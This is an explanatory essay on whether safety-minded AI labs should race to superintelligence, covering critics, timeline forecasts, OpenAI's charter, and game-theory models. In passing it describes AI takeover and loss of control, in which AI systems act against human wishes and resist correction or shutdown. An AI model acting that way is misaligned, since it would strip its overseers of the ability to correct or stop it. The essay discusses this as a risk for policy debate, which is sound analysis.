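# Should safety-minded AI labs race to superintelligence first? The argument and its critics

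## What the racing argument says and who makes it

The racing argument is that a safety-minded AI company, or a coalition of them, should build the most advanced AI quickly, because less careful rivals would otherwise build it first. Its defenders mostly share the fears of people who want AI development to stop. They think very capable AI may arrive within years and could kill everyone, and they conclude from this that safety-minded developers should build it soon.

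In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, after three years of training models there and at its competitor OpenAI. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, a colleague at Anthropic, answered that the fear was real. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%, and said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. Smith (2026) reprinted both statements in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, which gave a count of 170 million views for Coxon's. Thompson (2026), in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, asked why people at the labs are building AI if they think it could destroy the world.

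Money and status surely explain some of why safety-minded labs race. The racing argument is the justification people offer, and their other motives don't determine whether it is right.

### Terms

Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as able as skilled humans at most cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human in nearly every domain.

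People with short timelines believe that AGI or superintelligence will probably arrive within a few years. Some timelines had become very short by November 2026, when METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, had just reported on how fast AI was speeding up AI research. Zvi Mowshowitz recorded the reaction in *AI #194*. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo now had an intelligence explosion in 2027 as his baseline. An intelligence explosion is the extreme form of recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of its own successors. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano saw a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months". Mowshowitz thought people had moved their estimates too far.

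Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, even when nobody is checking. If alignment fails badly enough, the result is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot correct or stop them.

In the AI race, a lead is the number of months a follower would need to reach the leader's present capability. A developer or country has a decisive strategic advantage when it is far enough ahead to dominate every rival. Concentration means that a few developers hold frontier AI, and fragmentation means that many do. Pacing is deliberately slowing capability gains, without halting them, so that safety work can keep up. A full halt risks a compute overhang, a buildup of unused computing power that could make capability jump suddenly once development resumes.

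### Six premises

Defenders of racing seldom set out everything they assume. Put in order, it comes to this:

1. Superintelligence is near, and someone will build it.
2. It is safer in a few responsible Western hands than in many.
3. A developer with a lead can spend that lead on safety, and will.
4. Alignment is unsolved, and solving it needs frontier models.
5. Winning is worth the risk that racing adds.
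6. Racing does not make rivals race harder, and no coordinated alternative does better.

Therefore a careful developer should go fast.

The racing argument assumes that someone will build superintelligence anyway. Otherwise, a careful company could keep the world safe simply by not building it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, relies on a version of this assumption in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), which describes the arrival of powerful AI as a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable". But Common Dreams, in *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, reported that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, had urged companies to stop taking the arrival of superintelligence for granted, as if the only open question were how to build it.

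Some critics of keeping advanced AI in a few hands do not share the fear of an AI takeover that motivates it. Naam (2026), in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, calls concentration of power the greatest risk and wants AI capabilities spread widely, though he says he would reconsider if a single model could pose a material extinction risk. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, also names centralised control as the biggest danger and considers fears of an AI takeover overblown. Both objections depend on a takeover being unlikely, so they will not be decisive for someone who thinks one is likely.

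Premise 4, that alignment is unsolved, is an odd one for a defender of racing to insist on, because it is also the critics' main reason for stopping. It supports racing only if alignment research needs frontier models, since a lab that falls behind would then lose access to the systems whose behaviour it has to understand.

A made-up example shows how much the argument depends on its last two premises. Suppose a careful lab has a 30% chance of reaching superintelligence first if it holds back and a 60% chance if it races, and that superintelligence ends in catastrophe 20% of the time when the careful lab builds it and 50% of the time when a careless rival does. Holding back then carries a 41% risk of catastrophe (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.5) and racing a 32% risk (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5), so the lab should race. Now suppose that racing also makes everyone hurry, which adds ten percentage points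 to the risk whoever wins. Racing then carries a 42% risk, so the lab should hold back. On either set of figures, a coordinated slowdown that brought the risk below 32% would be better than racing. People who agree about which labs are careful can therefore still disagree about whether a careful lab should race.

### Racing as a fallback

The most explicit recent defence of the racing argument comes from Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of runaway AI progress. However, Alexander (2026) says in *Against SURA* that his first choice is a global pause on AI development, hopefully lasting decades. He calls this Plan A, a label he borrows from the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that the group's own Plan A depends on a joint regulatory regime with China.

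Alexander's fallback, for a world in which the pause never comes, is Plan C. It goes in steps:

- Companies that take alignment seriously build up the longest lead they can over those that do not.
- On the brink of superintelligence they agree a pause among themselves, which can last as long as their joint lead.
- They "burn the lead" on alignment research, working with AI systems far more advanced than today's.
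- They release a superintelligence that they hope is aligned, at the last moment before the other companies overtake them.

The lead might be six months for one company or two months for a pair. Alexander calls the plan dangerous but says that without a global pause it is hard to think of a better one. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, reproduces an exchange in which Alexander gave a really good version of the plan a better than 90% chance of working. This was a rough estimate. Alexander started from a 25% chance of doom in the world he actually expects and judged that a well-run Plan C would carry a little less than half that risk. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, found it "extremely wild" to expect anyone to solve alignment with a lead of six to twelve months.

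Alexander argues against a position he calls SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"), which holds that careful companies must stop even if nobody follows, and that their employees should quit. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replied that a company could stop conditionally, move its staff to alignment and products, and resume training if the others kept going. Most of Alexander's objections to SURA don't apply to a conditional stop, which gives a careful company acting alone an option besides racing and surrender.

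Much of the debate that followed was moral. Alexander was tired of people asking why the opponents of the doom machine were building it, and he answered with comparisons. He supports the Democrats as the lesser of two evils. He would not ask Ukraine to surrender because war is evil, or ask one country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes these comparisons and offers his own. Drug cartels in Mexico are arming to overthrow the government, and a second militia arms to do so first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy afterwards. Pace asks whether the government should reward the second militia.

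In Alexander's cases, the better side's success is good or at least tolerable, whereas Pace's militia, if it succeeds, does the very thing it set out to prevent. Which comparison fits AI depends on how likely a careful developer is to lose control of its own system, and an analogy can't establish that likelihood. Mowshowitz flatly rejects the argument that someone else will do the bad thing anyway. But he concedes what he calls Alexander's strongest point, that a global pause probably will not happen and a large share of the good outcomes would then have to come through the fallback.

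### Three positions that resemble it

Accelerationists also want speed. Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, dates effective accelerationism, or e/acc, to late 2022, when an anonymous Twitter account began to preach following the "will of the universe" towards ever greater intelligence. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen spread a milder version. Accelerationists regard catastrophic risk as a doomsday fantasy. They worry instead about state power, regulation that shields big incumbents, and the lives and breakthroughs that would be lost to delay. Believers in the racing argument mind a great deal when a careless competitor speeds up, while accelerationists have no particular reason to. Both groups do point to the harm of delay. Amodei (2026), for example, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that AI could cure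 most major diseases within five to ten years.

Racing out of national self-interest is harder to distinguish from the racing argument. TVW notes that President Trump has stressed the importance of America winning the AI race over China, and for that purpose it matters little whether the winner is careful. Justen observes that people in Washington invoke "beat China" to argue both for blocking chip exports and for selling chips liberally. In principle, the racing argument differs in its purpose, which is safety for everyone, and in its last step, where the leader stops and uses its advantage for safety.

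In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, compares Alexander's Plan C with a jingoistic post by an American technology entrepreneur. He concludes that the two plans differ in tone but are functionally the same. In both, AI is dangerous, we are the good guys, and so we should accelerate before the bad guys catch up. He is right about the early stages, in which a nationalist and a follower of Plan C would behave alike. Their actions would diverge only if the leader stopped to work on safety, which is premise 3, and until then no outside observer could tell which plan was under way.

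The last position close to the racing argument is the policy of staying near the frontier without pushing it. Its supporters say that a company needs to be near the front, though not necessarily ahead, to do three useful things, which Justen lists: carry out the research that aligning advanced AI requires, set voluntary standards that competitors feel pressure to copy, and warn governments when something looks wrong. Amodei calls the second a "race to the top". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says this means showing that responsible practices are possible and using recruitment, customers and the press to spread them, rather than rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. A company can do this from second place. He complains that Anthropic runs both races at once and so draws others into both.

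### Who holds it, and who rejects it

As Justen recounts, worry about who would reach superintelligence first has shaped the AI industry since its beginnings. Eliezer Yudkowsky, now the best-known advocate of stopping AI development, wanted in 1998 to reach the technological singularity as fast as possible. In 2010, by then much more worried, he introduced two founders of DeepMind, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, to Peter Thiel, who invested within weeks. In 2015 Sam Altman and Elon Musk founded OpenAI, in part to keep Hassabis from creating an "AGI dictatorship". In 2021 seven senior OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic, reportedly because they did not trust OpenAI's leadership on safety. These two attempts to put AI in safer hands each added a competitor, though nobody knows what the field would look like without them.

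OpenAI's founding motive is an early form of the argument, in which the danger was a single rival laboratory. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the argument to countries in 2024, saying that the United States should stay well ahead of China, partly so that it can slow down for safety when it matters most without falling behind. Amodei proposed an "entente strategy" the same year, in which a coalition of democracies gains a clear lead in powerful AI and uses it to bargain.

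Anthropic's own reason for existing is more guarded than any of these. Amodei describes a "middle way" between not building AI, which he writes would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, and building it too fast, which he considers reckless. Since September 2026 he has wanted the whole industry to slow its capability gains. His position rests on a belief he sets out in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He rejects the picture of AI as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because he thinks the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it. If he is right, it matters enormously who is in front, but a careful winner gains very little if the danger is nearly the same whoever builds superintelligence.

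The second view is roughly that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded. Aaron Scher of MIRI told TVW that superintelligence built with current methods and current understanding "would go catastrophically wrong", and he made no exception for responsible builders. He also cited an AI Impacts survey of AI researchers, in which he said the median answer was something like a 10% chance that the technology kills everyone. Katja Grace, who co-founded AI Impacts, has criticized the comparison with an arms race. The side that holds back in an arms race loses, but she argues that an individual player in AI may do better to go slowly even if others hurry, because a hasty victory could destroy the winner too.

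The fullest academic rebuttal is by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025). *Against racing to AGI* argues that racing substantially raises catastrophic risks, including nuclear instability, and undermines technical safety research. It also argues that the winner may gain less than racers suppose, since it might not get a decisive strategic advantage, and that cooperation between states, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence, is a much less dangerous alternative. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that the racers' best motive, keeping an adversary from dominating everyone, is an equally good reason for an agreement under which nobody does. They conclude that racing is in no one's self-interest, which, if true, would defeat the nationalist case for racing as well as the altruistic one.

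### Tegmark's two camps

In October 2025 Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, asked people who work on AI safety to say which of two camps they belong to. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (Tegmark, 2025), he names them Camp A, "Race to superintelligence safely", and Camp B, "Don't race to superintelligence". In his account, people in Camp A say superintelligence is inevitable because of capitalism, a lack of regulation or China, so their own company or country should build it first. People in Camp B say racing is bad because superintelligence would be uncontrollable, or would lead to tyranny, disempowerment or extinction.

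Tegmark's evidence for the split is a pair of public statements. In 2023 people from both camps, including Amodei, Altman and Hassabis, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The 2025 statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it can be safe. Tegmark invited the chief executives of all the American frontier companies to sign, and none did. He admits that a signature is an imperfect test, since an employee at one top company told him that only fear for his career kept him from signing.

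Tegmark also says that Camp A tends to favour voluntary commitments, while Camp B tends to favour binding standards like those the US Food and Drug Administration applies to medicines. That correlation has since weakened. In November 2026 Amodei asked for laws that would let authorities block the training or release of models that fail safety requirements, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

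Many of the first replies were about the question itself. One commenter thought the distinction was real and important, but feared that the polarising title would split people into two camps when they might otherwise have held more nuanced views. Another welcomed the sharp distinction because people who want to prevent superintelligence for now and people who don't are trying to do very different things. Commenters disagreed about whether "never build it" and "not until it is safe" belong together. Most who discussed this thought they do for the present, since both mean stopping now.

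Defenders of the racing side also responded. A commenter who leaned towards Camp A complained that its opponents call for a worldwide ban without explaining how it would survive American politics or a war in Europe, and wanted something closer to the New START nuclear treaty. Another, writing as an OpenAI employee, refused to sign, saying that nobody agrees on what superintelligence is and that a prohibition might drive companies or nations to develop it in secret. Others rejected the choice between camps. They wanted to pursue global coordination and prepare in case it fails, without asking a relatively responsible developer to stop alone.

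*Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a separate post on the forum, develops that last position into a different division, based on what people work on. Plan 1 is to get international coordination that stops the race, and to build aligned superintelligence later. Plan 2 is to make the transition to superintelligence go well even if the race continues. The two are compatible, and the post includes an imagined statement from a typical Plan 2 researcher, who says that a halt would be safer but looks very unrealistic. The post argues that even this researcher has reason to support a halt publicly, because far more money already goes to Plan 2 and a halt would be worth having even though it is unlikely. It also describes a less admirable group, who want the status of building superintelligence first and have persuaded themselves that they will be the safest. The post raises the concern that Tegmark's question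 pushes sincere Plan 2 researchers to side with this group.

One commenter replied that anyone who has given up on stopping the race has a reason to want the more careful lab to go faster, so the plans do conflict. Another listed the reasons sincere people give for racing first and stopping later: a long pause could become unstable, its enforcement could grow into a stifling bureaucracy, and world leaders may refuse any serious halt until they have seen a frightening demonstration, which somebody must first build.

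*Plan 1 and Plan 2* suggests that people in Camp A would likely welcome a halt, but this is a guess with no survey behind it, and how many would is unknown. Alexander clearly would, since he ranks a global pause first and would race only if that fails. Amodei, however, considers a halt or a temporary pause both hard to achieve and undesirable, according to Mynavi News, though he thinks companies should now slow down as far as safety requires and has delayed training Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks. A workable treaty would therefore resolve Alexander's objection to stopping but only part of Amodei's.

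## Is superintelligence near, and would someone else build it anyway?

The first premise of the racing argument combines two claims, that superintelligence is near and that someone else will build it if a careful lab doesn't. Either could be true without the other. Forecasters in 2026 disagree by more than twenty years about when superintelligence will arrive, and whether a treaty could come in time depends on that date.

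### Forecasts from 2027 to 2050

The fastest prominent forecast comes from the AI Futures Project. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have automated researchers and no humans than the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work arriving before 2028 at 35–65%.

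Lifland and colleagues changed their views most in response to METR's estimate that Anthropic now makes AI progress about twice as fast as it historically did, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI itself. They convert this into a 1.7-fold speedup from AI, five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. In the most aggressive version of their model less than three months earlier, such a speedup had less than a 4% chance of happening by November. Their simple extrapolations mostly give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to simulated histories that match METR's estimate, has a median of February 2027.

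When a model gives an event a 4% chance and the event seems to happen, either the model or the measurement is wrong. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3, so correcting one estimate about one company could move these dates a long way. The same group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had judged in August that the world was moving at 70–90% of the pace of *AI 2027*. It also clarified that the group's dates assume developers go as fast as is technically feasible, so the dates forecast what is possible without restraint and are not evidence that restraint will fail.

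OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher. By its own measurements, OpenAI has already reached an earlier goal, a "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, and people still set the research priorities. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June, says full recursive self-improvement is "not inevitable" but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

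The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts at the slow end of the range. It surveyed AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events. Its demanding definition of AGI requires a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree such a system exists before 2100. If that happens at all, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

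Definitions explain less of the gap than one might expect. Lifland and colleagues give about even odds that, before 2028, AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, which is at least as high a bar as the institute's. The institute's median expert gives AGI roughly a 20% chance by 2039 (25% of 80%). Some of the difference comes from the assumption that nobody slows down, and some from timing, since the panel answered in April and May, before METR's report. The rest is disagreement about how quickly AI research can speed itself up.

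Recent track records favour forecasts of faster progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with actual progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, but reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have worked well. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent did not expect AI to solve a Millennium Prize-class mathematical problem until about 2054. An AI appears to have solved one in September 2026, though the proof still awaits formal validation.

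The institute saw something similar during its own survey. It asked experts to forecast the longest software task, measured by how long it takes a human, that AI could complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The median answer was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours 6 minutes. But success at software tasks is still some way from replacing professionals in every office job. Todd notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

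Forecasters also change their minds a lot. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* shows that only one of the people it tracks moved their AGI forecast earlier during 2025, while everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 did so. They could easily reverse again. Most of these dates are also for AI that can do research or office work, and superintelligence is a further step. A toy model by the researcher Tom Davidson, one of the methods Lifland and colleagues consult, estimates that this step would take about a year, but only if AI can keep improving itself through software alone.

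There is therefore a serious possibility that superintelligence is near, but nobody has established that it is. A policy that makes sense only if superintelligence arrives by 2028 relies on the forecasters who predict the earliest arrival being right, while a policy that would be disastrous in that case relies on them being wrong.

### What short timelines change

If automated researchers overtake human ones in 2027, governments will have very little time to negotiate an agreement. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, 23 years after the first atomic bombs, and took effect in 1970. Someone who expects superintelligence to arrive before any comparable agreement will care a great deal about which developer is ahead at that point. If superintelligence arrives in 2050, there is time to negotiate, and a lab that raced ahead now would have to keep its lead for decades.

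Short timelines also leave less time for alignment. OpenAI admits that it does not yet know how to safely reach aligned, full recursive self-improvement, and that it cannot assume safety work will keep pace. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. This matters because the benefit of a careful lab winning the race depends on how much safer its system would be.

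In the earlier made-up example, racing reduced the total risk of catastrophe by nine percentage points. If time were so short that the careful lab's own system ended in catastrophe 40% of the time instead of 20%, holding back would carry a 47% risk and racing 44%. Racing would then reduce the risk by only three points, and slightly more haste among rivals would cancel that reduction.

So the same reason can make a person more worried about who wins and less able to benefit if the right lab does. Lifland and colleagues have some of the shortest timelines, but they call for a pause or substantial pacing rather than for careful labs to speed up. Ideally, they want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Their forecasts make such an agreement more urgent but also harder to reach in time, and a supporter of racing has to show that the difficulty outweighs the urgency.

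### If the technology comes regardless

The counterfactual argument assumes that superintelligence will arrive whatever one company does. If so, a careful company that abstains changes only who builds it, and abstaining makes the world more dangerous if the builder is less careful. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) attributes to Scott Alexander a version of this argument in which pressure to slow down mostly discourages the friendliest and most careful companies, so the reckless ones get there first.

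The argument holds only if a rival is highly likely, though not certain, to succeed. In the original version of the example, the risk was 32% if the careful lab raced and 50% if a careless rival built superintelligence. If the careful lab stays out, the risk is 50% multiplied by the chance that anyone else builds it. Staying out is then safer whenever that chance is below 64% (0.32 ÷ 0.5). If racing adds ten percentage points to the 32% risk, the threshold rises to 84%. These calculations count only the risk of catastrophe, and the benefits of AI would weigh in favour of building.

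A small case supports the counterfactual argument. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to give the Trump administration unfettered access to its AI for military use, and the government labelled the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI signed its own deal with the Department of War on 28 February (Desmarais, 2026, *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*). But supplying an existing kind of product is much easier than building something no one has built, so this quick substitution is little evidence about superintelligence.

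OpenAI's own computing records show another substitution. In August the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. Over the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59.2%, but other models took up about 85% of what Astra had lost. OpenAI concluded that computing power naturally shifts to other uses when new controls take effect. Stopping one project therefore may not stop the work, although here the same management controlled Astra and the other models and could have left the chips idle.

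The claim that someone else would build superintelligence anyway also leaves out when they would build it. If a rival were certain to succeed but took five years longer, there would be five more years for alignment research and diplomacy. Grace suspects that people habitually treat any temporary delay as worthless. The racing argument depends on a careless rival succeeding at about the same time as the safety-minded lab, which is a much stronger claim than that somebody will eventually build superintelligence.

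And the claim changes with the size of the group making it. Each frontier company can truthfully point out that the others would continue without it, but the companies can't all say this about all of them together. Grace complains that people ask what "we" should do without noticing which group they mean, and that a lack of good options for one group does not show that nobody has any. If American lawmakers would slow AI but for China, she writes, then China is in a great position to propose that both slow down. (Whether China is racing at all is a separate dispute.)

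### OpenAI's promise to step aside

OpenAI's 2018 Charter contains both a case for building AGI and a limit on doing so. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The Charter argues that OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence how AGI affects society, because policy work and safety advocacy would not be enough. This bases the company's strategy on the counterfactual argument that AGI is coming and only those who build it will have a say.

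OpenAI's Charter limits competition in the late stage of AGI development, which OpenAI worried would become a race without time for safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI committed to stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI's mission also counts as fulfilled if its work helps others achieve the intended outcome, so under the Charter the company doesn't need to build AGI first.

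This clause is sensible, because if careful labs exist to keep careless ones from winning, two careful labs have no reason to race each other at the end. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited the clause and a cap on shareholders' returns as parts of a structure meant to give the company good incentives. But the Charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements and does not specify who decides whether a competitor is careful enough or close enough to AGI.

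By late 2026 the two-year trigger no longer looks remote, at least on the faster forecasts. But Altman's April statement, *Our principles* (2026), contains no promise to step aside. He expects periods in which OpenAI will need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before proceeding. Desmarais compared the two documents and concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer competitor. That may go too far, since the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June. Even so, the later statement gives a general expectation instead of a specific trigger, which is weaker evidence that a lab racing for safety's sake would let another careful lab win.

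### Technologies that people slowed or gave up

Grace disputes the common view that technology follows an inevitable path. She writes that the world pursues hardly any of the technologies it could, and has held back some very valuable ones over safety or ethics. Her examples include nuclear power, geoengineering, genetically modified food and gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease kills 500,000 people a year. Early recombinant DNA researchers organised their own moratorium, then agreed on guidelines that prohibited some experiments.

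Human cloning and genetic enhancement are perhaps Grace's best examples of restraint. Both could make a country more competitive, yet countries with very different cultures barely pursue either, and as far as she knows they never explicitly coordinated. China imprisoned the man who edited babies' genes there. Economic pressure can also be weaker than it looks. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn this into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

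These cases refute the claim that people always build what is useful, but they are weaker evidence about AI in 2026. Grace wrote in December 2022, before the industry reached its present size, and few of the technologies she discusses seemed likely to give their first owner power over everyone else. Nuclear weapons did, and several countries built them. Restraint there meant limiting who has them, which Grace counts as impressive coordination. Most of her other examples concern delay, which would satisfy someone who wants ten more years of alignment research but not someone who wants superintelligence never to exist.

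Her other argument is that AI may lack the incentives of an arms race. She begins with a simple game in which two players each hold ten units of wealth. Building weapons costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes everything the other has. Each player then does better by building, whatever the other does. She next changes the game so that any building at all destroys everyone's wealth, and now nobody has a reason to build. The interesting game lies between these two, with a 50% chance of destruction if anyone builds. One player's expected results are then:

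| | Rival builds | Rival does not build |
|---|---|---|
| **Player builds** | −6 | −1 |
| **Player does not build** | −10 | 0 |

Each player should now copy the other. If both believe the other will hold back, neither has a reason to build. With these payoffs, always building is best when the chance of destruction is below 45%, copying the rival is best between 45% and 90%, and never building is best above 90%. Grace stresses that the numbers are invented. Human extinction, for example, is far more than ten times as bad as the cost of building AI, and a larger penalty for destruction would make building less attractive. The game also gives both players the same chance of causing disaster, but the argument for racing depends on those chances being different.

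A more elaborate model of hers allows such differences and is more relevant to the counterfactual argument. In this model, unaligned AGI has only a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival spends nothing on safety and is more likely to misuse AGI if it wins. A player who spends everything on safety has no chance of winning, but the rival gets half the benefit of that work. The player does best by working only on safety, because getting the rival halfway to full safety is worth more than a chance of winning without any safety work. Abstaining from the race therefore changes how the winner builds AGI as well as who wins. This result depends entirely on the 50% transfer, and a careless rival might ignore other people's safety research.

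### Whether being first matters

If someone else will build superintelligence anyway, that is a reason to hurry only if it matters who builds it first, and for most inventions it has not mattered. Alexander made this point in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, some time before he defended Plan C. Edison got rich from electricity, but his descendants don't rule the world, and every developed country has electric light. Cars and computers followed the same pattern. Nuclear weapons were different, because a country without them had only ordinary bombs. Alexander thought AI was usually more like the stealth bomber, where being two years behind means having something slightly worse.

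He made an exception for a fast takeoff, in which AI improves itself so quickly that a small lead becomes overwhelming. But he expected anyone to be "pretty doomed" then, since nobody could correct the AI between one level of ability and the next. He criticized people as inconsistent for dismissing alignment by saying AI is just another technology, then refusing any delay on the grounds that there is a race to win.

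This is a strong objection to racing for national advantage. It is much weaker against the safety-minded version, which takes alignment seriously. Alexander made a second exception for that version. If somebody worked out how to align AI, he wrote, the best outcome would be for everyone to adopt the solution, and the second best would be for those people to win. He called this academic at the time because nobody knew how to do it. Plan C drops the condition that the solution comes first. Its careful companies would build a lead and use it to look for one. Alexander also doubted then that takeoffs would be fast, because he thought computing power would limit them. The November forecasts make fast takeoffs harder to dismiss. That strengthens the case for caring who is first, but by his own earlier reasoning it also strengthens the case for expecting the race to end badly.

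### The careful labs that joined

Critics of racing also point to the industry's history, in which distrust of DeepMind helped produce OpenAI and distrust of OpenAI helped produce Anthropic. Whether this made things worse depends on what effects each new lab had, and a single lab can have several.

One possibility is that a careful lab takes customers, staff and influence that would otherwise have gone to a worse one. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, so their departure created a new company without adding researchers to the field. By April 2026 investors valued each company at around $800 billion, according to Desmarais. Without Anthropic, some of its revenue and authority would presumably belong to OpenAI. But OpenAI is still at the frontier, and taking market share is of limited use if a single careless developer can cause the catastrophe.

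A new lab can also speed up the whole field, by making discoveries earlier or by pushing others to hurry. METR's estimate of doubled progress concerns Anthropic, which is awkward for the company's defenders. Todd adds that *AI 2027* imagined the largest AI company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion. But a lab can lead the field without having sped it up, because the same researchers and chips might have produced similar models elsewhere at about the same time.

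A lab with a reputation for care can recruit people who would never have worked for one they thought reckless, which adds to the total effort going into AI development. Grace observed in 2022 that many people from AI safety had gone into building AI, some of them to run the companies. This effect could grow with the lab's reputation, and it would occur even if the lab deserved that reputation.

The labs reply that they have to be at the frontier to influence what happens there, and that working with the most capable models improves safety research, a claim that has both supporting evidence and critics. They can also point to warnings that carry weight because they come from a leading lab. In June, Anthropic said the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt frontier development, as Scientific American reported in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself.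 Critics aren’t convinced*. Anthropic also published internal data on how much AI was accelerating the company's work, which no outsider could have done. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, noted that the company was valued at almost $1 trillion and preparing to go public. These financial stakes don't make the warning false, but they make it hard for Anthropic to be the first to act on it.

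Some evidence could separate these effects. Hiring records would show whether a careful lab's researchers came from other frontier labs, from safety research or from outside AI, and where they go when they leave. Investors' records would show whether the older labs were its backers' next choice. Rivals' internal schedules would show whether those companies moved up their own launches around the time of the lab's big releases.

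The strongest evidence would come from a careful lab stopping for a long time. If its staff and customers moved to competitors and the next advance arrived on schedule, the lab had mostly been doing what others would have done anyway, and the counterfactual argument would hold for that lab. If the next advance came later, the lab had been speeding up the field, and stopping would gain time. OpenAI's two-week pause in training and Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks are probably too short to show which is true.

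## Is AI safer in a few Western labs than in many hands?

Even if somebody is bound to build superintelligence, a careful lab has no reason to hurry unless some builders are safer than others. The second premise of the racing argument is that a few responsible Western developers are safer than many developers of every sort. This premise covers both how many developers there should be and who they should be. Researchers have built mathematical models of the claim about numbers, while the claim about who should build it rests mostly on judgements about particular governments and companies.

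### Why fewer might be safer

Competition gives AI companies a reason to be less cautious. A company that delays a model for more testing can lose customers to one that doesn't, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, and much of the harm from an unsafe model would fall on people outside the company. Anthropic, for instance, runs classifiers that detect and block output about making biological weapons. They account for close to 5% of the cost of running some of its models, and nothing requires a company to keep them. Amodei fears a prisoner's dilemma in which companies remove theirs to save money.

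The more companies there are, the more likely it is that at least one will drop its classifiers, and one may be enough for somebody planning an attack. If each company had an independent 10% chance of dropping them (an invented figure), the chance that at least one would do so would be 27% with three companies and 96% with thirty.

Concentration also limits who can get hold of a model. Every developer stores its models' weights, the numbers that training produces, and a thief who copies the weights has the model. With fewer developers, there are fewer places to guard. Some undemocratic countries also host large datacentres, and Amodei notes that their governments could in principle seize them and use the AI running there.

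Small groups pose a different danger, because a sufficiently capable model could supply the expertise they lack. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that killed 14 people with sarin gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, also tried to produce anthrax and Ebola but failed because it lacked the expertise.

An agreement should also be easier to reach and verify when there are only a few developers. The pause among leading companies in Alexander's Plan C, for example, fails if even one refuses. Governments inspecting frontier training also have fewer sites to visit and staff to interview.

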